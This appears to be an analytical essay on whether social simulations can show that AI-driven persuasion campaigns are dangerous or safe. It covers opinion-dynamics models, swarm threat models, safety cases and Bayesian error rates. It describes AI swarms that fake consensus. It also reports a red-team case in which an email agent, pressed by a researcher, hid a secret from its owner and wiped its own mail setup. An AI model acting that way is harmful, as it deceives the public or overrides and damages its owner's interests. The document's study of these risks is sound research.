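# Social simulations as evidence of AI persuasion risk and as evidence of safety

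## What social simulations are and what is asked of them

A social simulation is a computer model of many interacting people, which researchers run to see what patterns arise in the group. Around 1970 the economist Thomas Schelling used the method to show how mild preferences about one's neighbours can produce a segregated city, and social scientists have since applied it to voting, riots and the spread of rumours. In the last few years researchers have also used it to study whether AI systems that write and post on social media could shift what a whole population believes. This is hard to study directly because nobody can ethically try it on a real country, and platforms share little of the data that would reveal a campaign already under way.

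Readers often accept a simulation in which influence spreads as enough to show that the harm could happen, but when the influence fails to spread, they often object that the simulation leaves out too much of real life to show that anything is safe. Treating the two results differently may be sound logic or a double standard, and judging which it is requires some knowledge of what these simulations compute.

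### How a simulation runs

Every social simulation needs simulated people, called agents, and a rule for who can influence whom. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reviews the many models that physicists have built from these parts. One of the simplest is the voter model, in which each agent holds one of two opinions and has a set of neighbours in a network. The computer picks an agent at random, and that agent copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. If the agent has ten neighbours and three disagree with it, it switches with a probability of 3/10. The computer repeats this step many times, and the researcher watches whether the population settles on one opinion. Even a technical choice, such as whether agents update all at once or take turns, can change the outcome.

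In the bounded-confidence models behind *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026), agents hold opinions on a continuous scale and adjust them only when they meet someone whose opinion is close to their own.

Simulations of influence campaigns add a social media platform. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built a detailed one, and it helps to follow a single post through it. The main runs contain 10,000 civilians, the ordinary users whose beliefs the researchers track. Each has an account, a persona, a place in a network of followers and a score from 0 to 10 on the belief in question, for instance trust in public institutions. A run with a campaign adds 1,000 operator accounts and a hidden manager program that sends them instructions. Suppose an operator publishes a post attacking the courts. The post does nothing merely by existing. It has to turn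 up in a civilian's feed or search results, and the civilian has to encounter it there, before the system logs an exposure. A language model acting as judge then rates the post's relevance, direction and persuasiveness, along with its confidence in that reading. Finally a fixed formula works out how far the civilian's score moves:

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is the judged persuasiveness of the post, τ the civilian's trust in its source, u a weight for how readily this civilian updates, r a weight that shrinks when the civilian has already seen the same post, λ the rate at which this particular belief changes, d the direction in which the post pushes and γ the judge's confidence. Because these factors are multiplied, the belief doesn't change if any of them is zero. For example, a post can't shift a civilian who has zero trust in its source, however persuasive the judge finds it.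 A process that is in neither the formula nor the platform, such as an argument over dinner, also has no effect in the simulation. If such a process affects the real outcome, it is an omitted mechanism.

Beliefs drift in the simulation even without a campaign, so Olejnik and colleagues run the same population again without the operators and subtract that drift from the change seen with the campaign. If trust in institutions fell by 0.5 points with the campaign and by 0.2 without it, they would attribute 0.3 points of the fall to the campaign.

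The voter model is rule-based, meaning that the researcher writes the short rules the simulated people follow. In a language-model population, a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) plays each person instead. The researcher describes a character and what that character can see, and the model produces the next post and perhaps a new opinion. Usman and Williamson (2026) ran a small simulation of this kind in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*. Twelve agents with different personas discussed a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI-made content, for six rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a post of up to 180 characters, restated its stance and its confidence, and voted on up to five posts by others. In the trials with a feed, those votes ranked the posts the agents saw next.

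*IO Factory* mixes the two kinds: a language model chooses the actions and judges the posts, while a written formula updates the beliefs. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats how much to leave to the language model as central to designing such simulations. A rule such as "copy a random neighbour" is easy to understand but open to the objection that people don't behave that way. A language model has learned a great deal about how people talk and argue, but nobody can say exactly why it changed a character's mind. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) lists further problems, including stereotyped characters and agents that "recall" events they never experienced.

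### The threat under study

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a policy article, gives the fullest account of the danger that *IO Factory* represents. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to engagement and to how people respond, need little human oversight, and can operate across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts repeated fixed scripts, and detectors caught them because the accounts behaved too much alike. A swarm could run thousands of personas that write in different styles, post at different hours and test which wording works.

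Synthetic consensus is the route to harm that bears most directly on simulation. People take cues from what their peers seem to believe, so many apparently independent voices may persuade where a single voice would not. Schroeder and colleagues also describe harassment that drives its targets out of public life, fabricated text that ends up in the training data of later AI models, and slow-growing doubt about courts and electoral commissions that makes postponing an election look acceptable.

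This threat model rests on argument rather than measurement. Schroeder and colleagues call the routes to harm "conditional claims", tie them to platforms that reward coordinated messaging, and name trends that could blunt them, such as growing scepticism towards unverified content. The best-known campaign they discuss, the Russian Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation of 2016, failed on the usual measures. It had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and one percent of users saw 70 percent of its content. They reply that the operation also aimed to sow distrust, and that it was held back by the cost and slow pace of human operators, which AI could remove. This may be right, but it is a projection. In October 2026, a central research priority in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) was still to turn the swarm into something researchers can test and measure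 by degrees.

Simulation appeals to defenders because they cannot see how a swarm makes its decisions. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agent-based simulation "may be the only reliable window" into its behaviour. Three of them, Schroeder, Cha and Kunst, later co-wrote *IO Factory*.

The term "AI persuasion" easily confuses three steps that the swarm account links in a chain. First, an AI system may persuade the person talking to it. Experiments on people measure this directly. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India, in which researchers told a model to manipulate people's choices on topics such as investments and dietary supplements. Success on one topic did not predict success on another, and King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily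 predict behaviour outside it. Second, the belief may spread, either because a persuaded person passes it on or because other people hear it from so many accounts that it looks like common opinion. Social simulations are meant to study this step. Third, the belief may harm a society, but only if enough people act on it to damage an election or an institution.

Persuading individuals does not guarantee that a belief will spread or that people will act on it. A chatbot that wins arguments may reach few people, and a belief that spreads widely may not change anyone's vote. A post that barely persuades its readers can still matter if millions read it.

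### Results, thresholds and safety cases

A positive result is a simulation outcome in which AI-driven influence spreads or shifts the population's beliefs. *IO Factory* reports three such results. Across 13 matched pairs of runs, the campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132 points on the 0-to-10 scale, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points. These shifts are small, but chance does not explain them well. Olejnik and colleagues state that they do not estimate real-world persuasion.

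A null result is an outcome in which influence does not spread, or shifts beliefs by too little to detect. Usman and Williamson obtained one when they tested whether coordinated accounts persuade more than a single account. After the opening round, they showed every simulated person one hostile post per round. The posts came either from a single account or from four accounts that put the same argument in different words. On a stance scale from −3 to +3, four accounts shifted stances by 0.057 points more than one account did in the main set of language models, and by 0.040 points less in a set of larger models. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The result concerns only the advantage of several sources over one at equal exposure, not how far AI-written posts move people in general. Usman and Williamson write that it "does not imply that coordination is harmless", because real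 campaigns can also extend their reach, target subgroups and exploit people's social identities.

Such results matter outside research because AI developers have begun to commit to risk thresholds, levels of capability or expected harm at which a developer or regulator must act. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an exploratory threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. The definition covers the persuasion of people who interact with the model and the large-scale harm that could follow, but it does not explicitly include the spread of influence from person to person in between. Google considers the risk from a model acceptable if the model reaches none of the framework's capability levels.

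A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and they presume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. If a system is weak enough, its developer can make an inability claim, which holds that the system could not cause a stated harm in a stated setting even if someone tried to make it do so. A developer making such a claim about mass persuasion would naturally cite null results from simulations.

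### The asymmetry and the rival view

Defenders of the unequal treatment argue that a single example is enough to show that something can happen, but no number of failures can rule it out. This appears to be true of simulations. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, note that modellers mostly accept that growing a pattern from simulated agents identifies one set of conditions sufficient to produce it. A null result covers only the tactics, network and population that the researcher included, and a real adversary can look for others.

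On the rival view, both kinds of result are only as reliable as the model, since the simulated swarm succeeded only within a simulation. Zhao and colleagues stress that a modeller can generate the same pattern in many ways, some of them unrelated to its real causes. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Carl Craver, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales will multiply numbers, but most humans do not multiply that way. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) also warns that generating a pattern does not make the mechanism unique or empirically valid. Language models add a further risk, because a researcher can word the prompts so that the agents produce the desired pattern more or less on instruction.

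The known faults of simulated people bias results in both directions. Starnini and colleagues report that language models reproduce the results of many experiments on people but often exaggerate the size of the effects, which would favour positive results. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* cites an earlier finding that language-model agents drift towards accurate information and consensus whatever persona they play. This drift would favour null results in a simulation of disinformation.

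Defenders of simulations reply that exaggeration affects only how much people's views change, and that showing a harm is possible requires only that they change at all. Critics answer that a change in the simulation is evidence about the real world only if the mechanism behind it exists there too. Usman and Williamson consider null results useful as well, because they see their simulation as a way to falsify or qualify threat models before anyone runs costly or risky studies on people.

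### Three senses of "plausible"

Some of this disagreement comes from the different meanings of "plausible". In the weakest sense, an event is plausible if someone can describe it without contradiction. Almost any simulation in which influence spreads will establish this, even if its agents are unlike real people. In a stronger sense, an event is plausible if it could happen through mechanisms known to exist, such as people trusting some sources over others and feeds promoting popular posts. A possibility claim asserts plausibility in this second sense. In the strongest sense, a harm is plausible if it is likely enough to act on.

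Zhao and colleagues' scale helps separate the first sense from the second. A simulation at level 0 is a sandbox with no stated target. At level 1, the researcher has defined a target, say polarisation measured as clusters of opinion, and the simulation produces it by whatever means. Level 2 adds a hypothesis about which parts of the program stand for which parts of the world, for example that feed ranking drives the polarisation. Level 3 adds evidence, such as starting opinions taken from surveys, a ranking rule modelled on a documented platform, or a test that weakens the ranking to see whether polarisation falls. *IO Factory* probably belongs around level 2. Its formula uses factors from persuasion research that are supposed to influence people, but Olejnik and colleagues leave calibration against real observations to later work.

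The scale does not cover the third sense, and Zhao and colleagues say explicitly that it does not settle whether a model is "plausible enough". That depends on how probable the harm is, how bad it would be and the downsides of acting. In one illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A system with a one-in-a-million annual risk of such an event would exceed that limit tenfold, even though hardly anyone would call an event that unlikely "plausible" in conversation.

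## What a positive or a null result can prove in principle

A social simulation computes the consequences of what the researcher put into it. If influence spreads in a run, then the rules, starting conditions and random draws of that run were together enough to make it spread. Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, describes every run as a deduction and every state the simulated society reaches as a theorem. This holds even when a simulation uses random numbers, because the computer generates them with a fixed formula from a starting number called the seed, and using the same seed again reproduces the run.

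A positive result proves what would happen if the simulation's assumptions were true. *IO Factory* assumes that beliefs change according to a written formula. Its runs prove that a population whose beliefs followed that formula, on that platform, would lose some trust in public institutions. They don't prove that any real population's beliefs follow it. Repeating a run with new random seeds reduces the risk that the result is due to chance, but it doesn't test the formula, because every repetition uses the same one.

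A null result is the same kind of deduction. When Usman and Williamson found no detectable advantage for four coordinated accounts over a single one, they established what follows from their prompts and choice of language models. Any reason to trust a positive result more than a null one, or the reverse, must therefore lie in the inference from the simulated society to the real one.

### From a simulated society to a real one

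Epstein himself wanted to explain patterns that people had already observed. *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 1999) gave the approach its motto: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." The motto means that generating a pattern in a model is necessary for explaining it. Epstein denies that it is sufficient because, as Zhao and colleagues also point out, a model may produce the right pattern through the wrong mechanism.

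Epstein's example comes from a simulation that he and his colleagues built of the Kayenta Anasazi, who farmed Long House Valley in Arizona between about 800 and 1300. He writes that the simulated households might have arrived at the true settlement pattern while "stumbling around backward and blindfolded", and that nobody would accept that as an account of how the Anasazi lived. If several sensible sets of rules fitted the pattern equally well, he would use psychology experiments to find out which rules people follow.

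The Anasazi researchers could compare each run of their simulation with a detailed reconstruction of where households stood over five centuries. Nobody has a comparable record of a society whose beliefs an AI swarm has shifted. Epstein sketches how a computer could search for rules automatically, by scoring each set on how closely it reproduces the observed pattern, then keeping and varying the best. Someone who ran such a search with "influence spreads" as the target would very likely find rules that produce that result, but this would be weak evidence that people follow those rules.

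*Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) examines how researchers draw conclusions about a real society from an invented one. Suppose a researcher varies the number of operator accounts, v₁, and measures the population's trust in institutions, x, while holding everything else (the network, the feed, the temperaments of the agents) at chosen values v₂*, …, vₙ*. The runs establish how x depends on v₁ at exactly those values. A claim about a real country needs the relationship to hold at other values too, since the country's actual values are unknown and the researcher chose the simulated values partly for convenience. That claim can't be deduced from the runs, and Sugden, an economist who builds such models, thinks it can be reached only by an inductive leap.

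He distinguishes several forms of the leap, two of which matter for AI persuasion. In an explanation, the modeller knows that the cause produces the effect in the model, that the cause operates in the world, and that the effect occurs in the world. The modeller then infers that the cause produces the effect in the world too. Schelling reasoned this way about segregation, and he could point to segregated cities. In a prediction, the modeller knows only the first two facts and infers from them that the effect will occur. A swarm simulation is a prediction, so it lacks the support that an observed effect gave Schelling's checkerboard model.

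One justification for the leap from a model to the world, which Sugden traces to John Stuart Mill, is that causes add up like forces in physics, so a cause has the same effect wherever it operates. Sugden doubts that this holds across economics, and it doesn't hold even inside *IO Factory*, where the factors multiply. Another justification is robustness. If segregation also emerges on boards of triangles or hexagons, the squares didn't cause it. This helps, but it only compares models with other models. Testing a swarm on several language models is a robustness check of this kind, and it will miss any fault the language models share.

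Sugden's own answer is credibility. He compares a good model to a realistic novel, whose people never existed but could have. The model's assumptions should be consistent with each other and with what researchers know about causes in the real world, though they need not match any particular town or market. This standard is sensible but demanding. A language-model population resembles a novel in that its characters have jobs, tempers and ways of talking. Fluent dialogue can make such a character believable even if it changes its mind for reasons that would not persuade any human.

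Even a credible mechanism may not produce the effect outside the model. Sugden illustrates his account with George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. Each seller knows how good their car is, buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer, and each car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner. If the price is $1,000 and quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same happens at every other price, and the market shuts down.

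In reality, people buy used cars every day. Sugden reads Akerlof's model as the extreme form of a real tendency, and Akerlof named guarantees, brands and other institutions that counteract it. A swarm simulation could likewise capture how people respond to repeated messages but leave out the moderators who delete the accounts, the opponents who answer back and the bored readers who scroll past. A claim that swarms could have this effect in reality needs some realistic setting in which these counterforces are too weak to stop it.

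### What people can learn from a merely possible model

Some philosophers require less of a model. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, argues that a model can justify a change in people's beliefs about the world even if nobody has shown that it resembles anything in the world. His example is again Schelling's model, in which a token on the checkerboard moves if more than half of its neighbours are of the other type, and the board ends up segregated. Schelling offered evidence only for the preference not to be in a minority. He invented the board and the way tokens move. Many people had believed that cities segregate only because their residents are racist, and the model still gave them a reason to doubt it.

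If this is right, a positive simulation of AI persuasion could be informative without any validation. But Grüne-Yanoff adds that one learns nothing from a model that presents a possibility "everybody already believes in". Few people think it is impossible for AI-driven influence to spread, so a positive run is more useful against a narrower belief, such as that a swarm can't shift opinion unless its accounts outnumber the real users. *IO Factory* had ten civilians for every operator, which gives anyone who thought a majority of accounts was logically necessary a reason to reconsider.

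By "possible", Grüne-Yanoff mostly means not ruled out by what we know. In that sense, the less anyone knows about mass persuasion, the more is possible, including the failure of every swarm. This is a weaker claim than saying that mechanisms that exist in the world could produce the outcome.

A positive run can still guide the search for those mechanisms. Grüne-Yanoff gives the example of the biologist Robert Trivers, who in 1971 modelled why larger fish don't eat the cleaner fish that remove their parasites. Trivers listed the model's conditions without knowing whether they held: hosts suffer from parasites, a new cleaner is hard or dangerous to find, and cleaners live long enough for the same host to use them repeatedly. Marine biologists then knew what to look for. A swarm simulation can give researchers a similar list to investigate, such as how much people trust unfamiliar accounts,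 how often the feed shows them those accounts, and whether a shifted belief lasts a month.

Null results can be informative on the same terms. The first Anasazi simulations included only environmental pressures (harvests, soil and water) and households' decisions about them. The simulated population fell sharply around 1300, but some households always stayed, whereas the real Anasazi all left the valley. The modellers had tried many variants of the decision rules. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that the failure should make us more confident that environmental pressure alone could not have emptied the valley. Epstein is a little more cautious and says one interpretation is that institutions or culture also played a role.

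So the null result was useful evidence about the mechanisms in the model, but it was wrong about the event. If someone had run this model in 1250 to find out whether the valley might be abandoned, they would have got a null result, and fifty years later the valley was empty. A null result about AI persuasion is likewise evidence that the simulated mechanisms don't produce the harm. It is evidence against the harm itself only to the extent that those mechanisms are the ones that would cause it.

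It is a fallacy to conclude that a simulation is correct because it matches real data, since an incorrect one may match them too. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) explain this in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, which discusses models of groundwater, climate and nuclear waste, some of which governments use to decide whether a site is safe. Two errors can cancel each other out. For example, simulated people might be too easy to persuade but see too few posts, so that the overall shift in opinion looks about right.

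Modellers also tend to adjust a model until it fits, and Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy". Even a model that genuinely fits past data may fail when conditions change. A simulation tuned to the human-run campaigns of 2016, for example, may not hold for AI swarms. A poor match shows that something is wrong, but not which assumption is at fault. Still, Oreskes and colleagues argue that the more numerous and varied the matches, the more probable it is that the model is sound. Their argument applies equally to predictions of harm and predictions of safety.

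### Testing programs and testing societies

Proof is possible in what Oreskes and colleagues call closed systems, such as an algorithm whose every part is fixed and known. The belief that one positive result proves danger while no number of null results proves safety has its clearest justification in computer science, where researchers have worked out in detail what they can and can't prove about programs. Around 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program but never their absence.

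Suppose a program reads a whole number x and divides 1,000 by x − 37. It works when a tester enters 5, 20 or 64, but entering 37 makes it divide by zero, and that single crash proves that the fault exists. If the program accepts billions of inputs, testers can try only a tiny fraction of them and may miss the one that triggers the fault.

AI researchers use the same logic when they attack their own systems. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) write that showing a vulnerability "requires only a single concrete counterexample", while showing robustness takes extensive evidence. They gave twenty researchers two weeks to break AI agents that had email accounts and could run commands on their own machines, and did not try to estimate how often failures occur. One researcher got an agent to agree to keep a fictional password secret from its owner, then pressed it to delete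 the email that contained the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. With the researcher's approval, it eventually reset its whole local email setup and lost access to its mail.

Their reasoning works because they tested the same thing they were making claims about. But they had ignored security recommendations that came with the agent software, so the failure proves a weakness only in agents set up that way. Someone who runs a social simulation tests one society and makes claims about another, and Dijkstra's remark does not cover that case.

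Program verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove programs free of faults, does cover it, because verifiers often work with a simplified model of the program. Take a second program, which reads a whole number x from 1 to 100, copies it into y, and divides 1,000 by x − y + 1. Since x and y are always equal, the divisor is always 1 and the division can't fail. Suppose the verifier's model tracks only the range of each number. Both x and y lie between 1 and 100, so in the model the divisor could be anything from −98 to 100. That range includes zero, so the verifier gets a false warning.

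The warning describes a case that can never occur, such as x = 5 and y = 6. Computer scientists call this a spurious counterexample. The verifier checks it against the program, finds that y is a copy of x, adds this fact to the model and repeats the analysis. In the revised model the divisor is always 1, so the verifier has proved, without running the program, that it never divides by zero for any of the 100 inputs.

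The first model was over-inclusive: it contained everything the program could do, plus some things it couldn't. A handful of tests is under-inclusive, since every test is something the program really does, but many things it does are missing. Let R be the set of real behaviours, M the set of behaviours in the model and H the set of harmful ones. Two rules follow:

- If everything in M is also in R, and M contains something harmful, then R contains something harmful.
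- If everything in R is also in M, and M contains nothing harmful, then R contains nothing harmful.

In a social simulation, a behaviour is a whole course of events: who posts what, who sees it, who changes their mind and whom they tell. The rules then give the following results.

| The simulation | Influence spreads | Influence spreads in none of its possible runs |
|---|---|---|
| omits real behaviours but invents none | The harm can happen | The harm may lie in what the simulation omits |
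| invents behaviours but omits no real ones | The harm may be spurious | The harm cannot happen |
| both omits and invents behaviours | The harm may be spurious | The harm may lie in what the simulation omits |

Existing simulations of AI persuasion belong in the bottom row. They leave out the argument over dinner, and they add agents who "recall" events they never experienced or respond to an argument more strongly than people do. Whether or not influence spreads in such a simulation, the result doesn't prove whether the harm can happen. Researchers could deliberately build a simulation that errs only by overstating harm, but trying to make a simulation realistic isn't enough to achieve this.

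The complaint that a simulation "leaves too much out" can apply to positive results as well as null ones. People usually raise it against null results, and with reason if the missing piece would have helped influence to spread. But leaving out restraints such as moderators, rival campaigns or boredom can let influence spread in the simulation in ways that it could not in the world, which undermines a positive result. Akerlof's model market similarly shut down because it left out guarantees.

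A simulation can also be unrealistic even when each of its parts is realistic. In the second program, x could be 5 and y could be 6, but not both at once. Similarly, a modeller might take the level of trust from a study of close friends and the number of exposures from a study of celebrity accounts. Both numbers could be accurate, yet there might be no account that people trust as much as a friend's and see as often as a celebrity's.

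Someone who defends the unequal treatment can fairly reply that a positive result doesn't require the whole simulation to be realistic, only that the one harmful run could really happen. This gives positive results a practical advantage, because a harmful run is a specific story that critics can check step by step, as the verifier did with x = 5 and y = 6. If they find an impossible step, they can discard the story. If each step and the combination are possible, the possibility claim is established. A null result offers no such story, so its defender has to show that the simulation leaves out nothing important and that the search covered every run the simulation allows, which a few dozen runs with random draws can't do.

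Only positive results that someone has checked against the world have this advantage. An unchecked harmful run is like a warning from the verifier's first model, which still has to be confirmed.

### How much a result should change someone's mind

A simulation result that proves nothing can still be evidence if the simulation would produce it more or less often when the harm is real than when it is not. Whether positive and null results should be treated differently therefore depends on two error rates. These are how often influence spreads in the simulation when it would not in the world (false alarms), and how often it fails to spread in the simulation when it would in the world (misses).

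Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain AI campaign would shift a certain population's beliefs. They can picture 1,000 worlds that match everything they know, with the campaign causing this harm in 300 of them and not in the other 700. They then consult one of two hypothetical simulators.

In Simulator A, influence spreads in 90% of the 300 worlds where the harm is real and in 70% of the 700 where it is not, which makes 270 correct alarms and 490 false ones. If influence spreads, the probability that the harm is real is therefore 270 out of 760, or 35.5%. If influence does not spread, the probability is 30 out of the remaining 240, or 12.5%.

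Simulator B rarely produces any spread. Influence spreads in 30% of the worlds where the harm is real (90 worlds) and in 5% of those where it is not (35 worlds). A positive result therefore raises the probability of real harm from 30% to 72% (90 out of 125). A null result leaves 875 worlds, 210 of them with real harm, so it lowers the probability only to 24%.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
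| Spread where the harm is real | 90% | 30% |
| Spread where the harm is not real | 70% | 5% |
| Probability of harm before the run | 30% | 30% |
| Probability of harm after a positive result | 35.5% | 72% |
| Probability of harm after a null result | 12.5% | 24% |

People usually treat a positive result as a serious warning and a null result as only mildly reassuring. This is right for Simulator B but backwards for Simulator A, where influence spreads almost regardless of the facts. A positive result from Simulator A therefore barely changes the estimate, while a null result cuts it by more than half.

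A positive result carries more weight than a null result exactly when false alarms are rarer than misses. To see why, let a be the chance of spread if the harm is real and b the chance of spread if it is not, with a greater than b. Then b is the rate of false alarms and 1 − a is the rate of misses. A positive result multiplies the odds of harm by a/b, and a null result divides them by (1 − b)/(1 − a). The first factor is larger when a(1 − a) > b(1 − b), which simplifies to b < 1 − a because a is greater than b. A positive result therefore carries more weight in Simulator B, which has 5% false alarms and 70% misses, while a null result carries more weight in Simulator A, which has 70% false alarms and 10% misses.

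The rules from program verification are the extreme cases of this. If a simulation produces only outcomes that can really happen, it has no false alarms, so a single positive result raises the probability to 100%. A null result lowers the probability to zero if the simulation includes every outcome that can really happen, even alongside some that can't, and its users have searched it completely, because it then has no misses. People who treat a positive simulation result as proof implicitly assume that the simulation never gives a false alarm. They seldom defend that assumption, and it looks doubtful for language models that exaggerate the effects of experiments.

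The same arithmetic shows that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, contrary to the saying. The estimate before the run has to equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each result is. For Simulator B, that is 12.5% of 72 plus 87.5% of 24, which comes to 30. If spread would raise the estimate of danger, its absence has to lower it, though the drop can be tiny if a null result was expected whether or not the danger was real.

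How small a drop can still matter is open to dispute. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer disputes the view that absence counts when researchers had strong reason to expect the evidence. He notes that scientists who study the deep past appeal to absent evidence even though they seldom have such reason. On his account, they are justified because the absence gives them a starting point for investigating the other assumptions around their hypothesis. A null result from Simulator B might be useful in this way. It lowers the estimate by only six points, but it can prompt the researcher to ask whether the agents were too stubborn, the network too sparse or the campaign too clumsy.

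Error rates also depend on how researchers use a simulator. Suppose someone tries twenty variants of Simulator B, with different prompts or networks, and counts the outcome as positive if influence spreads in at least one. If the variants err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and at least one variant will almost always detect a real harm. A positive outcome is therefore weaker evidence than a positive from a single variant, and a null outcome is stronger evidence than a single null. A positive outcome raises the estimate from 30% to only 40%, while null results in all twenty variants lower it to about 0.1%.

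In practice the variants would not be independent, because they would share most of their code and often the same language model. A mechanism missing from one would probably be missing from all. If they always failed together, twenty null results would provide no more evidence than one, and the estimate would stay at 24%. This is the best reason for caution about a long series of null results, and it applies equally to positive ones. If twenty simulations all exaggerate how easily people change their minds, their positive results provide little more evidence than a single one would.

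The numbers for Simulators A and B are invented, and a real simulator might resemble A on one topic and B on another. To find out, researchers would have to run it on cases where they already know whether influence spread. Positive results deserve more trust than null results only if the simulator's false alarms are rarer than its misses, so anyone who claims they do needs evidence about both rates. How high the probability should be before anyone acts is a separate question, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

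## Rule-based simulations of bots in social networks

Before language models could play simulated people, researchers studied online manipulation with rule-based models in which the manipulators are bots, automated accounts that pose as ordinary users. These models are crude, but their rules are short enough that a reader can fairly easily see which assumptions a positive result depends on, and what a null result from a slightly different model would have missed.

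### People who fall silent when outnumbered

The spiral of silence, a theory of public opinion by the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, holds that people fear isolation, so they keep quiet when those around them seem to disagree. Their silence makes the other side look stronger, which silences more people, and a loud minority can eventually seem like nearly everyone. In *Are social bots a real threat?*, Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) simulated this process to find out whether bots could start such a spiral.

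Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, reuse the model and set out its rules. Each simulated person holds one of two opinions and never changes it. Each also has a fixed willingness to self-censor, between 0 and 1, and a confidence that rises and falls. People speak when their confidence exceeds their willingness to self-censor. At every step, they look at which of their neighbours are speaking and compute

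δ = (supporters − opponents) / (supporters + opponents)

The program adds δ to a running total, which can't fall below zero, and converts that total into a confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose a user with a running total of 0.5 has four neighbours who speak, one who agrees with her and three who disagree. Then δ is (1 − 3)/4, or −0.5, so her total drops to zero and she falls silent. Silent neighbours don't count towards δ, so a neighbour who shares her opinion now sees one fewer supporter and may fall silent too.

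Without bots, this process produces a public consensus, and Ross and colleagues report that the most central person in the network determines it 60–70% of the time. In a highly polarised network, adding bots that made up 2–4% of the accounts could be enough to tip the opinion climate in two cases out of three, depending on the bots' position and on how densely people were connected.

Two cases out of three should be compared with one in two, because without bots each side should win about half the time if the sides are equally large and follow the same rules. If "tipping" means that the bots' side ends up dominant, the bots raised its chance from about 50% to 67% and changed the outcome in roughly one run in six. This is about as much influence as the single best-connected person had.

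The even split between the two opinions is probably the most important assumption. Cabrera and colleagues ran the model with 1,000 people and no bots, and found it more sensitive to this split than to anything else about the people. Changing how confidence and self-censorship were distributed at the start made almost no difference. When fewer than about 30% of the people held one of the opinions, almost nobody was still voicing it at the end. Bots promoting such an opinion would probably need far more than 2–4% of the accounts, though Cabrera and colleagues did not test this.

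The shape of the network also affects how strong a spiral becomes. Ross and colleagues used a network with a few highly connected hubs and no separate communities, and found that denser networks produced stronger spirals. Cabrera and colleagues kept the density constant but divided the network into ten communities, with 500 runs per setting. When the communities had no links to each other, the share still voicing the losing opinion was 20%. Adding links between communities reduced it to 1.5%, close to what Ross and colleagues had found without communities. In a second experiment, the share was 2.5% with two large communities and up to 10% with ten small ones. Communities can therefore preserve a losing opinion, and a spiral that bots start in one community may not reach the next.

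The simulated people in this model never change their minds, so in a secret ballot held after the bots' side had won, they would vote as they would have before. The positive result therefore concerns only the appearance of agreement, which Schroeder and colleagues call synthetic consensus. Real people might then adopt the opinion that seems to have won, but the model does not include that step.

### Fake accounts that fill the feed

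*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) simulates how bots affect the quality of the information people see. Simulated users follow one another, and each has a feed of limited length. At each step, a user either posts something new or reshares an item from the feed. Every item has a quality, such as how true it is, and an appeal, which determines how likely people are to share it. For human posts, the two are equal. Bot posts have zero quality but can be very appealing. If a feed contains three human posts with appeals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and a bot post with an appeal of 1, a user who reshares something will choose the bot post half the time.

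Lou and colleagues varied how far the bots infiltrated the human network, from 0.1% to 100%, and how much more appealing their posts were than human ones. Increasing either one lowered the average quality of the posts people saw. Quality dropped abruptly once humans followed about 1% of the bots, and beyond that point it was so low that making bot posts more appealing made little difference. Targeting popular users did little to lower quality further, and above the 1% threshold it reduced the damage, because the worthless posts piled up in a few feeds already full of them.

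Bot posts have zero quality by definition, so they lower the average wherever they circulate. The simulation adds two less obvious results, the abrupt threshold and the failure of targeting. Neither result is evidence about beliefs, since the model tracks only what appears in people's feeds.

Lou and colleagues also compare their runs with real data. On Facebook and Twitter, false or low-credibility articles were about as popular as accurate or fact-checking articles. The model reproduces this pattern with low infiltration and only mildly deceptive bots. With more infiltration or deception, it makes low-quality items more popular than good ones, which matches a different study of Twitter. Because the model can produce either pattern, matching one of them gives it only limited support. They also disclose that an earlier paper used a version of the model without bots to explain the equal popularity,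 and that they retracted that paper after finding an error.

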